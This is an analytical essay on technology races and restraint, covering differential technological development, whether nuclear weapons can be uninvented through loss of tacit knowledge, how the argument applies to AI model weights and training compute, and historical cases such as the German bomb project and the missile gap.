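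In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they can affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the summary *Differential technological development* quotes at length, adds that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context.

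*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs, Allan Dafoe and two others, applies the idea to research funding and regulation. Dafoe can consistently hold this position alongside his theory of competition, because little in that theory concerns the order in which technologies arrive.

Smallpox shows how much the order in which technologies arrive can matter. Columbus reached the Americas in 1492, and Edward Jenner introduced his vaccine in 1796. In between, epidemics killed a large part of the native population. Sandberg points out that there is no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, the world of 1800 would have had the same ships and vaccine, but many who died could have lived.

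The risk accumulates during the time between a dangerous invention and the one that protects against it. Suppose a new laboratory technique brings a 2 per cent chance each year of a disastrous man-made epidemic, until a vaccine against it exists. A ten-year gap then means an 18 per cent chance of disaster, and a two-year gap about 4 per cent. A government can shorten the gap by delaying the technique or hastening the vaccine, without preventing either.

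The smallpox example assumes that whoever had the vaccine would share it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) observes that people can use a vaccine as a weapon by denying it to others, and that invaders are said to have spread smallpox deliberately while relying on their own immunity. The conquerors of the Americas might have kept a vaccine to themselves. He gives other cases where protection is hard to tell from attack. A missile shield, for example, protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation.

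Bostrom's own classification of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, is now one of the most disputed. In 2002 he listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help to manage the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put it there. Sandberg applies the same principle to AI and wants safety methods to arrive before powerful systems do. He reports that researchers still argue over whether a fast transition would be safer on balance. People can therefore fully accept the principle and still disagree about whether to speed up AI.

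The difficulty of forecasting is a problem for attempts to steer a technology as well as attempts to relinquish it. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and military censors let him publish because they saw no use for the work. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells this story, thinks prediction is more reliable when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could tell it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

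### What each side says against the other

Advocates of restraint can object that steering accepts the race and may intensify it. Nielsen, who is broadly sympathetic to steering, says that steering assumes the cure for technology is more technology. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom was neutral about advances that help attack and defence equally, unless they came from "countries we identify as responsible". He welcomed those because they would increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Every government considers itself responsible, so two rivals who followed this advice would both speed up.

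Even the delaying half of the policy can have this effect. Nielsen cites ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2018 the United States pressed the company to restrict its sales to China. Slowing a rival this way can count as steering, but it may also convince the rival that it is in a race.

Steering also offers little to people who object to a technology in itself. Building better shelters first would not have answered Fermi and Rabi's objection to the hydrogen bomb.

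Supporters of steering can reasonably reply that if a technology is coming anyway, people who refuse to plan for it leave the order in which technologies arrive to chance. They can also deny that they simply accept the race. Bostrom imagined that nanomachines had become possible before anyone had a defence against them, and that some countries refused to regulate them. He argued that other states should first apply pressure, then use force if that failed. Joy had asked only for inspections and codes of conduct.

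The main objection to restraint in these views is that it lets less careful developers take the lead. Bostrom asked whether national bans on a destructive form of nanotechnology would make the world any safer if "less scrupulous countries" went ahead regardless. With a machine that copies itself in the wild, one breach could be enough to destroy everything, so even a nearly universal ban might fail.

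Maas replies that this is too pessimistic about whether others will go ahead, given how many technologies states have dropped. Nielsen compares a ban to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He thinks it plausible that opponents of nuclear power stopped or long delayed certain types of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, though they did not stop nuclear power altogether. A technology's commercial potential depends partly on public opinion, so someone who argues that a ban is hopeless cannot treat that potential as fixed.

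Sandberg's review of past bans partly supports both sides. He found that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible plants, when few people want it, or when a single authority sets and enforces the ban. They tend to fail when people can do the work cheaply and out of sight, when demand is strong, or when many parties are involved. Most countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and the bans have apparently worked because hardly anyone wants it. American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to move. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, which matters much more for a self-replicating machine than for one that does a little harm with each use.

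Bostrom himself found a weakness in the claim that refusal is futile. In the passages of *Superintelligence* that *Differential technological development* reproduces, he notes that scientists often say a funding cut won't stop a technology because somebody else will develop it. But researchers rarely turn down extra money on the ground that foreigners will do the same work anyway. He suggests self-interest as one explanation, then describes how even a largely altruistic person could build something harmful. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to its developer and a larger harm to everyone. If the harm will happen whatever the developer does, the developer may as well take the benefit. Bostrom illustrates this reasoning with a joke about people who feel fortunate to have won the grant to build a device that will destroy the world.

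This reasoning depends on refusal having almost no effect. If refusing lowers the chance of the harm by *q*, it does more good than harm whenever *q* × H is greater than B. When the harm is a thousand times the benefit, a reduction of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough. But the replacement developer may be more careless, and refusal could then raise the chance of the harm, making *q* negative. Settling the matter requires knowing who the other developers are and what they would do.

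### The facts in dispute

These views and the strategic-necessity view also disagree about moral principles, but much of the argument turns on five questions of fact.

- Can people undo an invention? Believers in strategic necessity say no, and Joy and Bostrom largely agree where the knowledge has spread widely. The programmes on Maas's list suggest that states can at least give up a capability before they have finished building it.
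- Is the rival really racing? The argument for strategic necessity fails if the answer is no, while a good vaccine is worth having either way.
- Must rational rivals race? They do in a prisoner's dilemma, but need not in an assurance game. Bostrom doubted that countries could always bargain their way to a treaty, even one that would benefit them all.
- Have moral reasons ever stopped a technology? Maas thinks genuine concerns about risk and obligation did so in a few cases. A defender of strategic necessity will look for a cheaper substitute or a poor weapon behind each of them.
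- Does refusal by one party matter? Joy's precedent assumes that it can, because the first country to build a weapon makes it easier for others to copy. The unilateralist's curse implies that each refusal matters less as the number of capable developers grows.

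## Whether an invention can be undone

People who say that nobody can uninvent the bomb usually mean that the knowledge of how to build it will last, so the capacity to build it will last too, and so somebody will always be tempted to build it again. Hardly anyone disputes the claim about knowledge, and most of the argument's appeal comes from it. But the conclusion that giving up a weapon is futile or dangerous depends on the claims about capacity and temptation.

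Knowledge of how to build something can easily outlast the ability to build it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gave an example in the London Review of Books in January 1997. Early atomic bombs contained an initiator, a small device that released a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction, and its key ingredient was polonium. Polonium is made in nuclear reactors, and half of it decays within months, so a stockpile doesn't stay useful for long. A country with full instructions and a stock of plutonium still could not build such a bomb without regular access to a working reactor.

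People can also keep the ability to make something after they stop wanting to use it. Many metalworkers could still cast a bronze sword, but military leaders don't worry about a rival making one first.

### Rearming in a crisis

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape nuclear deterrence theory, made the most troubling case for the uninvention argument. Four former American officials, including Henry Kissinger, called in 2007 for a world free of nuclear weapons, and President Obama adopted the goal in April 2009. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that hardly anyone had asked why such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

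He treated having the bomb as a matter of degree, measured by how many weapons a government could produce and by when. For comparison, he wrote that Switzerland does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He guessed that India, which had already made nuclear weapons, might need only a few weeks to make more with no production under way. He also thought that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, so only a whistle-blower was likely to expose a hidden stock.

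Suppose that every country has disarmed and a major war looks likely. Each responsible government must assume that the others will rearm, so each hurries to rearm first. To defend itself, the winner of that race might bomb its enemy's laboratories before they could produce weapons, threaten to bomb them unless the enemy let in teams to dismantle them, or try to kill the enemy's leaders while demanding surrender. In such a world, Schelling wrote, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". He allowed for one better outcome, in which the rivals quickly agreed to rebuild small arsenals together, under the inspectors already there to check that they had none.

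History gives him some support. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, and the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. He contrasted this with more than sixty-three years in which nobody had used one, despite some eight wars in which one side had them.

His scenario depends heavily on how long rearming takes. If two rivals can each build their first weapons in four weeks, a government that hears a rumour that the other is rearming has no time to check it. If each needs four years and inspectors would notice within six months, the rival has three and a half years to negotiate, sabotage the work or catch up. But slow rearmament is safer only if inspection is good, because a country that managed to hide its work until the end would hold a monopoly for years rather than weeks.

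Michael O'Hanlon, who is sceptical of abolition but does not oppose it, wanted any treaty to include clear rules for how the major powers might rearm after somebody broke it (Brookings, 2012). Such rules might prevent a panic, but they would also give every government a respectable reason to keep some of its laboratories ready, which is what worried Schelling.

### What later bomb programmes had to learn again

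How long rearming would take depends partly on what bomb-makers need to know. MacKenzie and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that building the bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. If nobody practises such a skill, it is lost when the last person who had it dies, even if written records survive. They concluded that a long enough break from building bombs would leave the bomb, in a qualified sense, uninvented. MacKenzie reprinted the whole study in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

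The opening case is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to bother joining, because once there was enough plutonium it would be easy to put a bomb together. The first plan for the laboratory had room for forty-three people, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Robert Serber had set out the idea of the bomb in his lectures to the first recruits in April 1943, so the extra people were not needed to think of it. Much of the work was practical, including making crucibles for molten plutonium, circuits that would set off a shell of explosive everywhere at once, and explosive charges without cracks or bubbles. In eighteen months the laboratory received more than 20,000 explosive castings for its test firings and rejected many more as inferior.

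Copying the American plutonium bomb took the Soviet Union much more work than expected, even though Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow, had handed over a fairly detailed diagram and description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, had his own design under way but decided that a copy would be safer. When he asked for seventy people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later recalled that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

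More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which gave Britain something better than a diagram. After an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote down what they remembered in a working manual that was supposed to save the country from starting again. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The explosive lenses, shaped charges that focus the blast inwards, shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The finished bomb was not a copy of the American one either, because the team thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and changed the core to allow for final assembly in the air. In 1944 planners had expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 it had over 5,000, with more than 1,000 working on weapons alone.

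None of the programmes for which MacKenzie and Spinardi found good dates was quicker than the original.

| Programme | What its designers could draw on | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Published nuclear physics | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's diagram and description | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Scientists back from Los Alamos, and their manual | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
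| France | No contact with earlier weapon designers | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Soviet training in nuclear engineering, and some shredded papers on implosion | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |

Later programmes were secret, so the evidence on them is thinner. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a detailed bomb design, reportedly one that had worked in a test, and that the Pakistanis still took several years to master the implosion.

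Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the best test of whether a country can make up for a lack of skill by buying technology. It seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. The Iraqis searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained computer programs relevant to weapons, and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found at least five designs, each better than the one before, but no final one. One inspector said he would not want to be nearby if the intended core fell off a desk. There are also other explanations for the slow progress. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply the plutonium, which forced the Iraqis onto the harder route of enriching uranium, and the bomb probably had to be small enough for a Scud missile.

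The dates in the table are weak evidence on their own, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Every one of these countries had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which was usually the bigger job, and nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The first tests of all the overseas programmes also seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the knowledge passes only from person to person. Livermore, in California, was the only laboratory to fail at first, even though it had access to all of Los Alamos's written records. Its first test, in 1953, left the tower holding the bomb standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of fuel, so its failure shows little about how hard it is to copy an existing design.

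However, I don't think the record is weak. If a good set of instructions was nearly enough to build a weapon, it is hard to explain why Britain needed a thousand weapons staff when it could already draw on what twenty insiders remembered.

### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters, to find out whether computers had made the designers' old craft unnecessary. By then a typical program for simulating a nuclear explosion had between 100,000 and a million lines, but the designers still did not trust it by itself. They considered a prediction pretty good if the force of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. One of them said that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half.

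Designers filled the gap with judgement. A newcomer with the right training in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully expert. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and given up. The factory floor also depended on designers' judgement. When a component arrived with a scratch, a designer had to decide whether the scratch mattered, and in the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

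Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in saying that only testing could keep their judgement sharp, which would make a ban dangerous. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. A harder problem is that nearly all the witnesses had worked on small, highly refined warheads, which leave little room for error. A large, crude bomb leaves more room, and a government rearming in a hurry would presumably settle for one.

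MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design and production stopped for about two generations, people could make nuclear weapons again, but they would have to reinvent them, because copying the surviving documents would not be enough. In the newspaper The Independent, they called the task "much harder than commonly thought".

They gave three reasons not to exaggerate the difficulty of reinventing the bomb. First, everybody would know that a bomb is possible, which the builders of the first one did not, and this alone would save a lot of wasted effort. Second, some of the skills would survive in other work, since people at nuclear power stations learn to handle plutonium and uranium, and the makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape a blast. Third, there might be an easier way to build one. Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, once claimed that somebody with enough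 fissile material could make a crude weapon with kitchen mixing bowls and hand-kneaded plastic explosive. Other experts disagreed, and Taylor later signed a less alarming assessment, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried it.

The important result for Schelling's argument is that if tacit knowledge were lost, rebuilding nuclear weapons would take years instead of weeks but would still be possible. Five governments without anything like today's computers each got from a decision to a test within about nine years, and a government that feared for its survival would be at least as determined. The extra years would matter most if inspectors were also at work. MacKenzie and Spinardi make this point too, imagining a world of open borders and good intelligence in which others would detect a country's effort before it finished.

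### Taking a weapons complex apart

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied that knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons is spread across many kinds of specialists, and that it changed form after the United States stopped testing. This counts against a fear raised in the original study, that a country could lose the art by accident as its last designers with test experience retired. If the laboratories stay open, chemists and engineers keep maintaining the old warheads and learn from the work, so the craft had changed between 1985 and 2007 but hadn't disappeared.

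Sims's reply is weaker if the laboratories close, because then the specialists scatter too. Dividing the know-how among many people might even make it harder to recover, since a government would have to train people in a dozen crafts and then get them to work together. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs for a bomb besides the will: physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage construction on a very large scale.

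In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), the political scientist Nick Ritchie bases a theory of disarmament on the idea that a weapons complex is a system people have to keep maintaining. Its parts are materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, including beliefs about what the weapons are for and whether a decent country should have them. A government disarms by dismantling this system. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which a country stops making something but keeps everything it needs to start again, and strong decline, in which the materials are gone, the experts have died or moved on, and rebuilding the system is extremely hard.

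Disarmament can therefore be more or less reversible. It is easiest to reverse if a country takes its warheads apart but stores the pieces. It is harder to reverse if the country also gives up its warhead factories, and harder still if it accepts limits on its nuclear power stations, which many governments would refuse. Schelling's nervous world is one of weak decline, in which disarmament is easy to reverse. Ritchie agrees with Schelling that nothing can guarantee against rearmament, since a state that did not care about time or cost could probably always rebuild. But a government can choose how difficult to make rebuilding, and the uninvention argument does not account for this choice.

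Some of the materials in nuclear weapons decay on their own. Most modern warheads need tritium to boost the explosion, and half of any stock of tritium is gone in just over twelve years. MacKenzie proposed in the London Review of Books that the nuclear states phase out their weapons over twenty years. By the end, a warhead hidden at the start would have only about a third of its tritium left, and it could eventually fail so badly that it yielded less than 1 per cent of its intended force. Plutonium and enriched uranium last far longer, and the records of them are poor. MacKenzie reported that the United States could not account for 2.8 tons of plutonium that should have been in its arsenal. Nobody seriously thought that anyone had stolen it, but it would be enough for more than 400 weapons at the roughly six kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb.

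Ritchie's main evidence comes from the United States in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, officers saw less reason to make a career in them, and the laboratories began to lose experienced people. Critics complained of "structural disarmament". Nobody had decided to disarm, but the nuclear weapons complex had begun to decay because people stopped working to sustain it. The government then became alarmed and reversed the decline, which shows the limits of the process. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

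### Giving up what still works

Another reply to the uninvention argument may make the dispute about skills unnecessary. Ward Wilson and David Barash, both critics of nuclear deterrence, point out that people often abandon technologies they still know how to make. An essay in Common Dreams, written after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, gives examples. The penny-farthing was popular in the 1870s and 1880s, and dangerous to fall off. The Stanley company sold more than ten thousand steam cars between 1897 and 1927. In the 1600s soldiers could carry a hand mortar, a short gun that fired a grenade with a burning fuse, but the fuse could set off the grenade while it was still in the barrel. Armies stopped using the hand mortar because it was dangerous to its owner and not very useful, although nobody had banned it or lost the plans.

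This is a good answer to the claim that knowledge alone keeps a technology in existence, but a much weaker answer to Schelling. Most of the examples are things that people replaced with something better, as they replaced bronze with iron, and the hand mortar never worked properly. The argument works only if nuclear weapons are like these, and the essay claims that they have never been very useful. If that is true, the case for keeping them already fails without any argument about invention, and if it is false, examples such as the penny-farthing are irrelevant.

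In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Alex Bollfrass (2009), then at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, defended the claim against Schelling. He relied on Wilson's argument that destroying cities, which is what nuclear weapons do best, has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. A few hastily built bombs would be a poor tool for defeating an army, so governments in a disarmed world would be less eager to rush to build them and less frightened when a rival did. Bollfrass added that the great powers would never have disarmed unless they already believed this and had improved their relations with each other.

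His last step is doubtful. Good relations may well be necessary for disarmament, but Schelling's crisis comes later, perhaps decades later, when relations have gone bad. By then the people who accepted Wilson's argument may have left office. Bollfrass himself agreed that every responsible government would keep a plan to rearm.

A weapon's usefulness also depends on the country considering it. MacKenzie argued in 1997 that nuclear weapons were already close to obsolete, because the United States and its allies had overwhelming superiority in conventional weapons and could soon put a missile through a chosen window. That may be a reason for the United States to give up its nuclear weapons, but it is also a reason for a weaker country facing those missiles to want a bomb.

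The bomb also differs from the steam car in that the first country to rearm in a disarmed world could gain a great deal, while nobody gains anything by owning the last steam car on the road. If Schelling is even partly right about what a few bombs can do, the weapon becomes more valuable to a country that keeps it as the others give it up. A country can give in to this temptation even after promising to disarm, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly continued its biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons.

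The abandonment reply is most helpful where the strategic-necessity view is already weakest, with technologies that offer no large advantage. Abandoning a technology that does offer one requires changing either the advantage or how people see it. Ritchie thinks people's views can be changed, and mentions slavery and chemical warfare as practices that a country like Britain would now find very hard to make respectable again. Moral argument obviously contributes to that kind of change, but it works slowly, and a rival's public may not hear the same arguments.

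### Model weights and training runs

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These weights are very nearly the machine itself, whereas a bomb design is only a description, which is why Khariton's team needed four years to turn one into a bomb. Someone who copies the weights gets the skill that went into them without having to learn it, and needs only a small fraction of the computers that trained the model to run it. They can also keep the file indefinitely, since nothing in it decays as tritium does.

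A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can take down the official copy and stop improving the model, but it can't recall the copies others have made or stop their owners from training them further or removing their safeguards. The argument that an invention can't be undone is therefore correct for published weights, and it applies to them even more strongly than to the atomic bomb.

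If a company keeps a model's weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model over the internet, it can switch the model off or delete it. But if thieves copy the weights and pass them around, the company is in the same position as if it had published them.

Training a new model at the frontier takes more than the public algorithms that Nvidia's William Dally cited to the senators. A developer also needs many advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, using machines from the near-monopolist ASML. It needs electricity to run the chips for months, and staff who have done this before and can tell when a training run is going wrong. Governments could restrict all of these. If they stopped the supply of new chips and closed the largest data centres, the published papers and the knowledge that such models are possible would remain, but for a while nobody could build a better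 one.

Ritchie's distinction between weak and strong decline applies here too. If companies stopped training but kept their data centres and teams, they could start again within weeks. Each would know that the others could do the same and that the first to resume might gain a lead, so they would be somewhat nervous, like the countries in Schelling's disarmed world. Going further and giving up the data centres would be expensive, because the same chips also run existing models for customers and do ordinary scientific work. The British government would face a similar difficulty with its civilian and military nuclear industries, which Ritchie describes as deeply entangled.

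The need for skilled staff may be the least durable of these barriers. MacKenzie and Spinardi observed that know-how stops being tacit when people build it into a machine that others can buy. If a model can do much of the engineering needed to train another model, anyone who has its weights also has that know-how and can copy it as often as they like.

Cost becomes a weaker barrier over time. In the mid-1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those in the American weapons laboratories of the early 1970s. Better methods also make AI models cheaper to train. Suppose that a model of a certain ability costs $100 million to train today and that the price halves every year. It would cost about $3 million in five years and about $100,000 in ten, which a small firm or a rich individual could afford. The real rate is uncertain, and a halt at the frontier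 would probably slow it, because the leading developers find many of the savings. Even so, nothing suggests that training a model of fixed ability will stay expensive for nearly as long as enriching uranium, which still takes a large, specialised plant some eighty years after the first bomb. A government that relied on cost to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to monitor smaller training runs each year.

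## Whether the rival is really racing

The argument for strategic necessity requires a rival who is actually building the technology, but in 1950 it was enough for Truman to hear that the Russians could build it. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that the United States twice raced against a rival who wasn't racing. In the 1940s, scientists believed they were racing Hitler to the atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s, defence analysts believed the Soviet Union was about to have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Belfield says both rivals had already decided against an all-out effort, so the main result was to bring the weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and by around five years for the missiles.

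He takes most of his history from Richard Rhodes's account of the making of the bomb and the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. Historians and declassified documents support his main point about Germany. They also show that he gets one important fact about the missiles wrong and that the Soviet decision was less of a refusal than he suggests.

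### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and several of the physicists who pushed for an Allied bomb, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, were Jewish refugees from Europe who had good reason to fear a Nazi one. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that American scientists were most afraid in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

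Compton had no intelligence about German work. He estimated when German physicists would finish by assuming that they were as capable as his own and had started earlier. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped his case for a bigger American programme.

The German physicists understood the possibilities about as well as he thought. But at almost the same moment, Germany decided not to make the bomb a priority. Belfield gives three reasons. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. The materials and workers were needed elsewhere. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Wellerstein emphasizes the size of the effort, and adds that the Germans thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else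 would succeed. They continued modest research into reactors.

Each side misjudged the other by assuming it had reached the same conclusion. The Americans concluded that a bomb was feasible and assumed that Germany must be building one, while the Germans concluded that it was too difficult and assumed that nobody was. Later in the war, somebody asked Heisenberg about a rumour that the Americans had a bomb ready for Dresden. In a recollection that The Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes, he said he had thought this "extremely unlikely, but not impossible".

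The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because it could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while "definite possibilities" pointed the other way. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was referring to the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the advancing troops to seize German laboratories, reported that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon. Groves wasn't fully convinced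 until the Allies had captured the scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once the German threat had gone.

This largely confirms Belfield's account, though Wellerstein thinks the fears were justified until 1942, when the United States and Germany were in similar positions. The belief that Germany was racing became false just as the Americans were moving from research to production, and the first good evidence against it came more than a year later.

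### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957, and within weeks the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had no successful test of its own until November 1958. Analysts at RAND worried that a large enough Soviet force could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

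The American agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give each agency's 1960 forecasts, and the numbers fell quickly in two later estimates.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
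| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Belfield, quoting Ellsberg, says that the June 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, when the United States had about forty. But the declassified text, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives a range of 50 to 100 launchers. Even the September estimate, in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gave a handful only as its lowest possibility. Historians now put the number at four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, and Ellsberg seems to have attached that figure to the wrong document. The correction doesn't support the claim that the Soviets led in missiles, because the September figures still put the United States ahead, but it does mean that Washington learned the truth in stages, as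 it had with Germany.

The June estimate also shows how careful analysts got the number wrong. They had found no conclusive evidence of a finished launch site outside the test range, so they used Compton's method again. They calculated that one large factory could have built 200 to 300 missiles by then, worked out what the Soviets could do with forces of various sizes, and judged that Moscow was aiming for several hundred launchers. Their best clue was that the Soviets were testing missiles at "a deliberate pace rather than on a 'crash' basis". The head of intelligence at the State Department still objected that the estimate was too low. He wanted it to include the largest force the Soviets could possibly have, which he put at 200 launchers, because policymakers needed to plan for it.

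CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with correcting the earlier figures, which it calls "reasonable, although erroneous". By September analysts had identified launch complexes and ruled out many suspected sites. The Air Force still dissented and predicted about 250 launchers for mid-1963. A later National Intelligence Estimate put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963, within the range the other agencies had given.

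That later count casts doubt on Belfield's claim that the Soviets decided in 1958 against building up an ICBM force. According to the September estimate, they instead built only a few because their first missile was too cumbersome to deploy in numbers, and they hurried to develop a better one. They had also built about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. The Soviet Union was racing after all, but it was behind and had so far put most of its effort into medium-range missiles.

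Belfield's shorter example, the bomber gap, follows a similar pattern. In the mid-1950s, American estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber fleet in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had about 30 of the M-4 bombers that had caused the alarm, and they built only 93 in total.

Belfield blames secrecy for keeping belief in the missile gap alive, since officials sidelined dissent from the Army and Navy and classified the new estimates above top secret. Secrecy is probably part of the explanation, but good information also does little to sway people who find the old story useful. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign, and Day argues that it is a myth that officials kept the truth from him until he became president.

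### Underestimated rivals

A reader objected that Belfield had picked two cases to fit his lesson, and Belfield agreed that they could not show a general pattern. He said he had wanted a memorable warning and would like somebody to count how often countries overestimate and underestimate their rivals.

There are many examples of the second mistake. American officials expected the Soviets to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four years. According to Time's report of Goudsmit's Senate testimony, German physicists told his mission that such a bomb was a hundred years away, and believed the Allies were even further from building one than Germany was. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* found that in the decade after the missile gap, analysts underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had previously overestimated it.

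Belfield suspects that overestimates are more common, because frightened people prefer to be safe and because armed services and arms makers get money by exaggerating threats. But those pressures were just as strong in the later 1960s, when the analysts underestimated. Until somebody counts the errors in each direction, history gives us reason to check whether a rival is racing, but not to assume that it isn't.

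### When a false belief justifies a sprint

Acting on a false belief can also be the right decision. Suppose that in 1942 an adviser thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Germany is building a bomb, and that a German monopoly would do 100 units of harm. An American sprint would prevent the monopoly but do 20 units of harm in total, including the harm of bringing the weapon into the world early. Waiting then has an expected harm of 0.5 × 100 = 50, against 20 for the sprint, so the adviser should recommend the sprint. That advice was still good if Germany turns out to have had no bomb project. With these numbers, sprinting is better whenever the chance of a German project is above 20 per cent.

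Belfield accepts this. He writes that the scientists were arguably right, given what they knew, to join a project meant to deter Hitler.

On the same numbers, a perfectly reliable spy would have been worth 10 units, half the cost of the sprint. The United States would sprint only when it needed to, so its expected cost would be 0.5 × 20 = 10 instead of 20. A spy who is right nine times out of ten would be worth 5. If that spy reports no project, the chance of a German bomb falls to 10 per cent and waiting has an expected cost of 10. If the spy reports a project, the United States sprints at a cost of 20. The two reports are equally likely, so the average cost is 15.

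Intelligence about a rival is useful, however, only to someone willing to change course. Groves wanted every suspicious sign explained away before he would disregard the German threat. Suppose that by 1944 the chance of a German bomb had fallen to 5 per cent, that a German monopoly would mean a loss of 100 units, and that finishing the American bomb would mean a further loss of 10. The expected loss from stopping would be 5 units, so the project should have stopped. Groves's rule makes sense only if a German monopoly would have been more than twice as bad as assumed here.

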